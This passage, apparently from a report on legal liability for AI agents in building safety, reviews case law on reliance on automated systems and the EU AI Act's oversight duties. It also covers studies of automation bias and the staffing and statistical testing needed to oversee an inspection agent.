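The prosecutions do not settle how far an operator may rely on an instrument. Total pleaded guilty, and juries do not give reasons for their verdicts. The sentencing judge, Mr Justice Calvert-Smith, criticized the companies' management more than their equipment, blaming "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety".

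### Waiting for the alarm

The civil claims over Buncefield led to a more detailed judgment, *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009). Mr Justice Steel had to decide whether Total or HOSL was liable for a supervisor's admitted negligence. He held Total liable, and also found its head office at fault for failing to set up an adequate system to prevent overfilling.

Control system data showed that staff had filled tanks to the high-level alarm on more than a fifth of occasions. The American industry standard that the judge used as a benchmark warns against controlling routine filling this way. Alarms are meant to signal an emergency, so someone should be comparing the level on the screen with the expected level before one sounds. The Judicial Communications Office's *Summary of Commercial Court judgment* (2009) describes the failure as "an improper reliance on alarms".

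There had also been a warning in August 2003, when the gauge on another tank stuck and the petrol rose about four metres without either supervisor noticing. That time the independent switch worked and closed the valve. The terminal's managers reported the near miss, but head office did not respond, and the company carried on as though the supervisors, rather than the switch, had prevented an accident.

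Total argued that written procedures would have made no difference because the supervisor knew his job and just had a bad night. Steel rejected this, reasoning that lax habits often develop in routine operations and that without written procedures the company had no standard for training or monitoring its staff.

A building manager who looks at a fire door only when an AI agent flags it is also working to alarms. A second model that checks the first may not help much if both rely on the same photograph, just as three alarms were no better than one when they shared a gauge. Buncefield's equipment was far simpler than an AI agent, but this part of the judgment should carry over well because it concerns what people do when a machine is usually right.

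### Drivers who stopped watching the road

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been looking at a phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Federal accident investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little about its operators' complacency.

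Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Because of the plea, no trial or appeal examined how to divide the blame. The outcome is a weak guide to a British building safety case, in which the prosecutor would normally start with the company.

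A Florida jury divided the blame between the driver and Tesla in *Benavides v Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and ran a stop sign at 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. McGee accepted that watching for the stop sign had been his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

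These admissions did not end the case against Tesla. The judge wrote that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes some of the evidence. In three months of owning his Tesla, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not given him more training or significantly restricted his use of the feature. The owner's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on a two-lane county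 road like the one where he crashed.

In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Reuters (2025) reported. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and did not have to pay his share. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

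The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have had software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting the appeal reply that none of these was standard in 2019. They also point out that McGee had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator, and say that such verdicts will deter manufacturers from adding safety features. Their first point has some force, since Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, but it is a weaker answer to the 23 strikeouts, which showed Tesla how this particular driver was using the system.

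The jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The victims in *Benavides*, by contrast, were bystanders who had not chosen to rely on the system. Residents of a block of flats are in much the same position when their landlord brings in an AI agent.

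A British criminal court would not divide blame for a safety offence by percentage, because each defendant answers for its own breach. Evidence like that used in Florida would still matter. If an agent's log showed that the manager spent two seconds approving its result for each of 300 fire doors, and the company saw the log but changed nothing, the company could hardly blame the whole failure on the manager.

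### Whose act is a computer's output?

Courts have generally treated the output of an automated system as the act of the business that uses it. In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), a tax dispute, brokers used software that could arrange an insurance policy without anyone at the insurer looking at the application. The High Court accepted that the insurer was still party to the contract. The insurer had chosen the software to make contracts automatically, so it did not need to know about each one.

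In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off the price data its platform relied on. The platform then automatically sold some customers' holdings to a trading program run by B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known such prices were a mistake.

No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal therefore asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. He had included an extreme price as a fallback in case market data ran out, not to exploit a mistake. A majority of the court held that the contracts were valid. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the prices.

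The majority's approach is harder to apply to an AI agent. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the court could trace the price to a choice the programmer had made. Nobody chooses in advance that an agent will approve a particular fire door with a broken self-closer. The trial judge had expressly left open how the law should treat a program that could be said to have a mind of its own.

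This gap matters less for most safety offences, because the prosecution does not have to prove what anyone knew. It could matter for the offence of knowingly making a false entry in a fire safety record. By analogy with *Quoine*, a court might look at what the people who configured the agent knew about its errors. Under Lord Mance's approach, it would also ask what a competent manager would have concluded from reading the entries. But both are civil approaches to mistake, and a criminal court would probably require proof of what the accused actually knew.

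*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is the simplest of the attribution cases. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's advice. The British Columbia tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650.

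The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. The decision of a Canadian small-claims tribunal is not binding in England, but its reasoning fits the English cases on delegation. If a landlord's AI agent wrongly tells a resident that a fire door passed its check, the landlord should expect a court to treat the statement as the landlord's own.

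### The letter that was not a decision

An Australian court appears to have reached the opposite result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. A tax officer entered details into a computer template, which generated a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest. Pintarich paid it on time, but the tax office later demanded more interest, saying that nobody had decided to waive it.

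The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but the officer had not reached it. The High Court of Australia refused permission for a further appeal.

Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how organisations make decisions. He worried that authorities could otherwise send people official letters and later disown them. His objection is strong on the facts because Pintarich had done exactly what the letter asked.

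The two lines of cases can be reconciled because they concern different questions. In *Moffatt*, the claimant wanted to hold a company to what its system had told him. In *Pintarich*, the court had to decide whether an official had used a power that Parliament had given to a person. An output can therefore count as a company's statement without counting as the decision or opinion that a statute requires.

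This matters for safety rules that depend on somebody's judgement, such as the lifting regulations, which rely on the examiner's opinion of each defect. If an AI agent writes "no defects" and the inspection firm's software adds the examiner's signature automatically, nobody has formed an opinion about the lift. On the reasoning in *Pintarich*, the report expresses a judgement that nobody made. The report might then fail to satisfy the regulations, even though residents could hold the building owner to it.

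A person's involvement somewhere in the process is not enough either. The tax officer had typed in the figures and caused the letter to go out, which is roughly what an examiner does by uploading measurements and pressing "issue". But if the examiner reads the draft, compares it with what they saw in the lift shaft and agrees with it, they have formed an opinion, even if software wrote every word.

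*Pintarich* does not bind English courts, and it concerned a public official rather than a private inspector. But British legislation suggests that Parliament uses express words when it wants to let a computer make decisions. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows certain benefit decisions to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The lifting regulations have no equivalent provision.

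### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

*Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) shows how strictly a court may treat a professional who puts their name to work produced by AI. In the first of two cases the High Court heard together, a barrister in a housing claim had cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI to write the document, but the court thought the barrister had either used it or cited fake cases deliberately. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist.

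The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work, and applied it equally to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. It referred the lawyers in the case to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings. It also expected managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical steps to prevent such mistakes.

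An electrical inspector is in a position close to the lawyer's. An inspector who signs a condition report vouches for each code in it, and a tenant or landlord who reads the report cannot easily tell that an agent chose the codes. Checking is harder for the inspector, though. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, while an inspector who doubts a code may have to return to the property and take the socket off the wall. Inspectors therefore have good reason to check the draft before leaving the site, but the difficulty of checking does not excuse signing a code that nobody has verified.

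### Reserved work under supervision

Some legal work is open only to authorised people, much as gas checks are open only to registered engineers. The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it an offence to "carry on the conduct of litigation" without authorisation. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* describes a dispute over legal fees in which a law firm's head of commercial litigation, who was not authorised, started the court proceedings. In 2025 the High Court held that someone in his position could assist a solicitor but could not conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision.

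In March 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed this in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others*. It held that "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to directing, controlling and taking responsibility for them. A solicitor who does those things is therefore the one carrying on the litigation, even if an unauthorised colleague performs the tasks. The judges relied partly on history, reasoning that solicitors had delegated work in this way since at least the nineteenth century and that Parliament had not meant to stop them in 2007.

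The solicitor must supervise properly. Some work will need approval before each step, but for routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample may be enough. According to Hodge Jones & Allen's *A Year Of Litigation About ‘Conduct of Litigation’*, the solicitors' regulator updated its guidance on supervision in June 2026 and confirmed that ultimate responsibility stays with the authorised person. LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) reports Lady Justice Andrews' warning that an offence still occurs if the unauthorised person is really the one carrying on the litigation.

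A safety firm might hope to use *Mazur* to let an AI agent do reserved work under a qualified person's supervision. Whether it can will depend first on what the particular rule reserves:

- The pressure rules already separate writing the scheme of examination from certifying it as suitable, so an agent can write the draft without any help from *Mazur*.
- Gas law reserves the check itself. A landlord could argue that an engineer "carries out" a check by directing it, but the signature rule points to someone who was there, not a supervisor who approved the results from an office.
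- Building control law requires a registered inspector to assess the plans. Even trainee inspectors who work under supervision have to register, so it would be odd if unregistered software could do the same work.

The delegation in *Mazur* was also to people, and the Court of Appeal did not consider software. A junior colleague can explain to a supervisor why they took a step, and both know that the colleague could lose their job. Software raises fewer problems in one respect, because only a person can commit the offence. But this does not help a professional whose supervision is nominal, since nobody qualified would then be in charge of the task.

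The court's separate treatment of mechanical tasks is more useful to someone buying an agent. It accepted that unauthorised people may do purely mechanical or administrative work, such as a postal worker delivering a letter that contains a claim form. Booking a gas engineer and filing the certificate are the equivalent tasks in safety work, but grading a defect is not mechanical, even if software does it quickly.

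### What a safety case would turn on

All of these courts looked to the person or company that had chosen to rely on the machine, rather than treating the machine as a wrongdoer. A system's good record did not excuse that person from watching it. The cases disagree more about how much checking is enough. *Ayinde* requires a lawyer to verify every AI-generated citation, while *Mazur* allows sampling for routine work. The difference probably lies in what the professional is vouching for. A court relies on each citation, as a landlord relies on each code in an electrical report, so whoever signs should check every one. Sampling is better suited to routine documents such as appointment letters.

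Suppose smoke from a fire gets through the door with the broken self-closer in the six-storey block and seriously injures a resident. The AI agent had passed the door from a photograph. The prosecution would first ask who had tested the self-closer. Nobody had, so the company failed to carry out the check that regulation 10 requires. The agent's accuracy on other doors would not change that. The company would have to rely on the due-diligence defence in the Fire Safety Order.

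The jury would then need to know what the company had learned before the fire. If a resident had reported another door that the agent had wrongly passed, and the company had repaired that door without asking how the agent missed the fault, its position would be much like Total's after the 2003 near miss. It would be in a better position if it had responded by having the caretaker test every self-closer, even if he had not yet reached the one at issue.

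The jury would also look at what the company told its staff. A caretaker who was told to open each door and release it, but only took a photograph, disobeyed the company. If the company told him that a photograph was enough, the fault lies in the instruction. Records of the work would help to show which happened. If the caretaker uploaded 60 photographs in ten minutes every quarter and the manager could see this, a written instruction to test each door would do little to help the company's defence.

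Finally, the supplier's documents could help either side. If the supplier had warned in them that the agent could not assess self-closers, the company had used it for a task it was not meant to do, as McGee did with Autopilot on a county road. If the supplier had advertised the agent as able to carry out the whole regulation 10 check, the company could explain why it had trusted the result, but it would still have to explain why nobody had tried the door.

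## Choosing the overseer and sizing the job

An employer that gives safety work to an AI agent also needs an overseer, someone who supervises the agent and can stop or correct it. The laws on oversight describe who this person should be but rarely how much work one person can supervise. The employer has to calculate that, and one overseer is often too few. If an agent writes 2,000 inspection reports a week and each takes ten minutes to check, the employer needs nine people checking full-time.

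### What the overseer needs

The overseer has to know the hazard well enough to notice what the agent has missed. In Great Britain, regulation 7 of the 1999 Regulations already requires a competent person to have this knowledge, so that person is the obvious choice. An office administrator could oversee the booking of fire door checks, but whoever accepts the results needs to know how fire doors fail.

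The overseer needs to know what the agent does badly as well as knowing about doors. The European Union's AI Act covers this most directly, by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits. An overseer who knows that the agent can't judge a self-closer from a photograph will disregard its passes on that point and ask the caretaker.

The overseer must also be able to see the evidence behind each result. A screen that shows only "pass" and a percentage gives far less information than regulation 7 requires employers to give an outside competent person. The overseer should have the photographs, the meter readings, the tenant's original message and the last report, and should be able to visit the building when these are unclear.

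The overseer also needs enough time. An employer that doubles the agent's output without giving the overseer more hours may breach regulation 7's requirement for adequate time, even if the overseer is an expert.

Finally, the overseer needs the power to stop work. The US construction rule requires a competent person to have authority to correct hazards promptly, and the AI Act requires a way to halt a high-risk system safely. In a block of flats, the overseer should be able to reopen a closed job, take a lift out of service and suspend the agent without having to persuade the manager whose budget depends on the agent.

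### The EU's oversight duties

The AI Act divides oversight of a high-risk system between its supplier, called the provider, and the business that uses it, called the deployer. *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

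They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. This is a modest requirement, since someone can be aware of it and still have only a minute to check each report.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities. An overseer who spots such a risk therefore needs the authority to suspend the system or a quick route to someone who has it.

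Neither article limits how many outputs one person may review. The Act sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing. Many companies have thought little about staffing. According to an article published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, teams asked to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough.

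A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the duties in both articles. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Lawmakers said one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

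A weaker duty already applies under the amended Article 4. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Does the Act reach buildings and bridges?

Annex III includes critical infrastructure, but Samsami (2026), a civil engineer, argues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* that this category is a closed list that omits buildings, bridges and tunnels. Samsami also reads the category as applying to managing and operating infrastructure, but not to designing or inspecting it. Software that rates the condition of a public bridge would then fall outside the high-risk rules, although an engineer might consider it the most safety-critical software on the project.

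The text largely supports this. The entry, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), covers only safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and an ordinary block of flats is not one of these.

For bridges, the argument goes slightly too far. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to its draft guidelines, treats a system that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk because helping to prevent a collapse protects road traffic infrastructure. The page excludes predictive maintenance where other safeguards remain in place, and software that checks photographs of newly installed electricity meters and advises a worker. An agent that grades cracks from annual bridge photographs looks more like these excluded examples, so Samsami is probably right about inspection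 software.

The category can produce odd results. Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but the same system in a block of flats would not fall under this category. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding, although national authorities are expected to follow them.

A building owner's software could be high-risk in two other ways. One is through product safety law, which covers products such as new lifts. AI that serves as a safety component of a lift could qualify if the lift needs independent assessment before sale. Under the Digital Omnibus, software intended solely for convenience, automation or efficient service has no safety function. However, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by describing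 the product as a convenience.

An agent can also be high-risk because of how it manages staff. Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or monitors their performance, so an agent that gives the difficult buildings to whichever caretaker finishes fastest could be high-risk even if its work on fire doors is not. Samsami therefore recommends classifying each function separately instead of the whole product.

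The Act does not apply to a landlord whose agent works only on buildings in England. Articles 14 and 26 are still a useful checklist for that landlord, because British safety law contains no comparable description of an AI overseer.

### Responsible charge in the United States

American engineers certify drawings and reports with a personal seal, and may seal only work they were in "responsible charge" of. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) publishes a model law that state licensing boards can adopt. Samsami reports that the law's August 2025 edition defines responsible charge, without mentioning AI, as full professional knowledge of and control over the work, including the ability to answer questions about the decisions made.

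State rules give more detail. North Carolina requires the engineer to have and use the authority to change or reject work while it is in progress as well as at the end, and to personally know the project's limitations and special requirements, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* similarly requires "a continuous process of examination, evaluation, communication, and direction".

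These rules create a problem for an engineer who sees only an agent's finished report. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) does not count reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them as responsible charge. An engineer using an agent should therefore choose what the agent examines, set the criteria for its ratings and check early results before the agent works through the rest of the building.

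The profession has begun to apply the doctrine to AI explicitly. In 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which require a licensee who uses AI to keep responsible charge of every aspect of the work. NCEES (2025) adopted a position statement on responsible use. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent that statement to its licensees in January 2026, but the board's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) makes clear that the statement is not part of Idaho law.

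The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) takes the firmest position, saying that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement or be held accountable. As a professional society's policy, it isn't binding by itself, and it gives little evidence about what AI can do. The point about accountability doesn't depend on such evidence, because a licensing board cannot discipline software.

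A practical test of whether an engineer was in charge of the work is whether they can answer questions about it. For example, an agent drafts a report on a car park, an engineer seals it, and the owner asks why it describes a crack in a third-floor beam as cosmetic. An engineer who was in charge can say how wide the crack was, which way it ran and whether it had grown since the last inspection. One who merely approved the draft can only repeat the reason it gives, and will struggle to say whether the rating would change with heavier vehicles on the floor above.

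The test can mislead, because an engineer who studies the file after an accident may explain a decision well despite having barely considered it at the time. Notes made during the work are better evidence. But the test takes little effort, and a British employer can use it too, by picking a few approved reports each month and asking the overseer to explain them without consulting the agent.

### Why people stop checking

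Training people about automation bias does not reliably prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given unaltered advice.

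The training did not enable the doctors to catch all the errors, although they were free to ignore the chatbot. Because every doctor had a chatbot, the experiment cannot show whether the bad advice left them worse off than no advice. Part of the gap may come from the loss of good advice.

Experience only partly protects an overseer from accepting an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The most experienced group graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that a senior inspector who would decide correctly alone will notice an agent's mistakes.

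Relying on AI may also weaken the skill that oversight depends on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

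This was an observational study, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, an inspector who spends all week approving an agent's reports could gradually become less able to correct them. Having overseers carry out some inspections themselves, without seeing the agent's results, is a sensible precaution.

Automation bias is stronger when verification is difficult, according to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that Samsami cites. An overseer can check a date against a certificate in seconds, but may have to visit the building to judge whether a crack is dangerous. People may therefore check the agent's most important judgements least.

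### When the overseer exists to take the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems without fixing them. Green proposes that agencies show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

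Many of the algorithms Green discusses make predictions that an official can't check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Safety inspection is often easier to oversee, because someone can open a fire door and see whether it shuts. This makes Green's proposal more practical for a landlord than for a court. Before relying on an overseer, the landlord can mix reports with known faults into the queue and count how many the overseer catches.

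In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what can happen when nobody does this. She compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure despite having little control over the system, and this blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

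One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a valve the signal to close, and the operators did not realise the valve had stuck open. An agent that marks a repair as complete when it has only ordered it would mislead an overseer in much the same way.

Elish's idea suggests that, before appointing an overseer, an employer should ask whether a careful person in the post could catch the agent's errors with the screen and hours provided. If not, the appointment does not protect residents and mainly provides someone to blame. The idea does not excuse careless overseers such as Rafaela Vasquez, the driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash, who was looking at a phone instead of the road.

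### Deciding before seeing the answer

Oversight can work better when the software makes people think before they accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the AI's explanation did.

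The participants disliked the designs that helped most, and they still accepted some wrong suggestions. Choosing ingredients is also very different from inspecting buildings, but the principle is easy to apply. The software can hide the agent's reading of the photograph until the caretaker has recorded whether each fire door closed, then send any disagreement to the overseer.

This works only if the first judgement has its own evidence, and not just the photograph the agent used.

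### Two thousand reports a week

A hypothetical property manager looks after several hundred buildings. Its agent writes 2,000 inspection reports a week from caretakers' notes and photographs, and a competent reviewer needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 333 hours a week, which would occupy nine people reviewing for 37 hours each. Because reviewers also have leave, meetings and site visits, 30 hours each is more realistic, which raises the number to 12.

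If the company appoints one overseer instead, that person has 67 seconds per report, even if they spend all 37 hours reviewing. They could check that each report has an address and a date, but not whether its conclusions are right.

Samsami argues that a company should state its review capacity as a number, alongside the volume it has to review, so that an auditor can test it. Neither the AI Act nor the doctrine of responsible charge expressly requires this figure, but an employer without one will find it hard to show that the overseer had adequate time.

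The company has three main remedies, which the table compares using ten minutes per report and 30 hours of reviewing per person.

| Remedy | Reports reviewed each week | Hours | Reviewers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire enough people to review everything | 2,000 | 333 | 12 | The cost may exceed what the agent saves |
| Limit the agent to what one person can review | 180 | 30 | 1 | People must write the other 1,820 reports |
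| Review 200 high-risk reports in full and sample 90 of the rest | 290 | 48 | 2 | Nobody looks at the remaining 1,710 |

Hiring more reviewers may not be the safest choice in practice, because 12 people reading similar reports all day may become as complacent as one. But the cost of hiring them does not automatically excuse the company from doing so, even where its duty is only to do what is reasonably practicable.

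Limiting the agent's output is a good temporary measure, particularly in the first months, when nobody knows how often the agent is wrong. The company can also remove reports that nobody needs. If the agent writes a new report each time a caretaker uploads another photograph of the same door, merging those reports saves time without reducing safety.

For most companies the third remedy will be the most practical, but its safety depends on how they sort the reports. If the agent decides which reports are high-risk, its mistake about a report can also keep that report from the reviewers. It is safer to sort by fixed facts, such as the type of equipment, a previous fault, a missing photograph or a resident who would need help to escape. The company should also give reviewers time to reach their own view first. If that adds five minutes to each of the 200 high-risk reports, the total rises to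 65 hours and the company needs a third reviewer.

Sampling can estimate an agent's error rate, but it misses most of the individual errors. If the agent wrongly passes 1% of the week's 1,800 lower-risk reports, that is 18 errors. A random sample of 90 will contain about one of them on average and miss the other 17. That may be tolerable for worn carpet but not for escape routes. Sampling also cannot replace an individual decision where the law requires one, as it does for an electrical condition report.

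Medicine offers good evidence for concentrating human effort on the riskier cases. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI software scored each mammogram, and normally only those with the highest risk went to two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

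A follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which the screening had missed. It found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, so the lighter reading had not led to more of these cancers.

However, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial supports using one reader instead of two for low-risk cases. The property manager wants to stop having a person read most of its reports, and it would need its own evidence for that.

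### Signs that oversight has become nominal

A company can usually tell from its own records when an overseer has stopped overseeing. The main signs are:

- The overseer approves nearly everything. If independent checks show that the agent gets 2% of its reports wrong, a careful reviewer of 2,000 should send back about 40.
- Approvals come faster than anyone could read. A 1,200-word report takes about five minutes at a normal pace, so approval after 20 seconds means that the overseer skipped most of it.
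- The overseer approves reports without opening the photographs or readings, or clears a whole day's queue just before going home.
- Approvals continue at the same rate when the overseer is on leave, or when the agent's output doubles.
- The overseer never visits a building, or managers routinely reverse the overseer's decisions to stop work.

A very accurate agent should have a high approval rate, so a high rate alone doesn't prove that the overseer is approving reports without checking them. An overseer who rejects reports at random to seem diligent is no use. Fast approvals aren't proof either, because an experienced reviewer may need only a few seconds to approve a simple change of appointment. Before drawing conclusions, the company should compare approval times for the same kind of report and test the overseer with reports that contain known faults.

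If the signs persist, the company should first look at the workload, because a reviewer with 67 seconds per report won't have time to open the photographs, even if told to be more careful. The company can stop the agent from closing jobs once the day's reports reach the number its reviewers can properly check, and leave the remaining jobs open until someone has reviewed them.

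## Checking the agent's work and keeping the evidence

A duty-holder should test an AI agent on items with known defects before relying on it. Once the agent is in use, the duty-holder still has to look for the defects it misses, and randomly checking the items it has passed is a poor way to find them. A duty-holder who may have to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable will need figures from both stages.

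A hypothetical landlord in England has 10,000 communal fire doors. Each quarter its caretakers film every door going through the two self-closer tests in the government's guidance, and an agent judges the films.

### False alarms and missed defects

Suppose 500 of the doors, or 5%, are defective. If the agent wrongly flags 10% of the 9,500 sound doors, caretakers make 950 needless visits, which take about 317 hours at 20 minutes each. If the agent also passes 10% of the defective doors, 50 doors stay broken, and any of them could let smoke into an escape route.

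As with the triage of tenants' reports, an overall accuracy figure counts missed defects, which can kill people, the same as false alarms, which mostly cost money. The landlord therefore needs a separate limit for each. Any test also has to include plenty of sound doors, because otherwise an agent that flagged every door would appear to perform well.

### Testing on known defects

The landlord starts with films of doors that a competent person has tested by hand. Suppose 59 of these doors are defective and the agent finds all 59. If it found only 95% of defects, its chance of finding the first two would be 0.95 × 0.95, and its chance of finding all 59 would be 0.95 to the power 59. That is 0.048, or just under one in 20, and a worse agent would have an even smaller chance. The landlord can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent finds at least 95% of defects. With 58 defective doors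 the chance would be 0.051, slightly above the 0.05 limit for 95% confidence.

If the agent finds 58 of the 59 defective doors, the test shows only that it finds at least about 92% of such doors. To show 95%, the landlord needs 93 defective doors if the agent misses one, and 124 if it misses two. The landlord must fix the number of doors and the permitted misses in advance. If it keeps adding films after a miss until the result looks good, the calculation no longer holds.

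A test that allows no misses also rejects many good agents. An agent that finds 98% of defects on average has only a 30% chance of finding all 59, so a larger test that permits a few misses is fairer to the supplier.

The calculation assumes that the defects are independent and representative. Fifty-nine films of the same broken self-closer count as one defect. The landlord's own caretakers should shoot the films in its own corridors, under the usual dim light and time pressure, and the supplier should not have seen the films before. Samsami notes that a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for evidence from conditions similar to actual use, and that suppliers in the construction sector publish no failure rates. The landlord will probably have to measure the failure rate itself.

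A good overall result can also hide poor performance on one type of defect. If only five of the 59 doors have a warped frame and the agent finds all five, the landlord can be 95% confident only that it finds at least 55% of warped frames. The test therefore needs enough examples of each especially dangerous defect.

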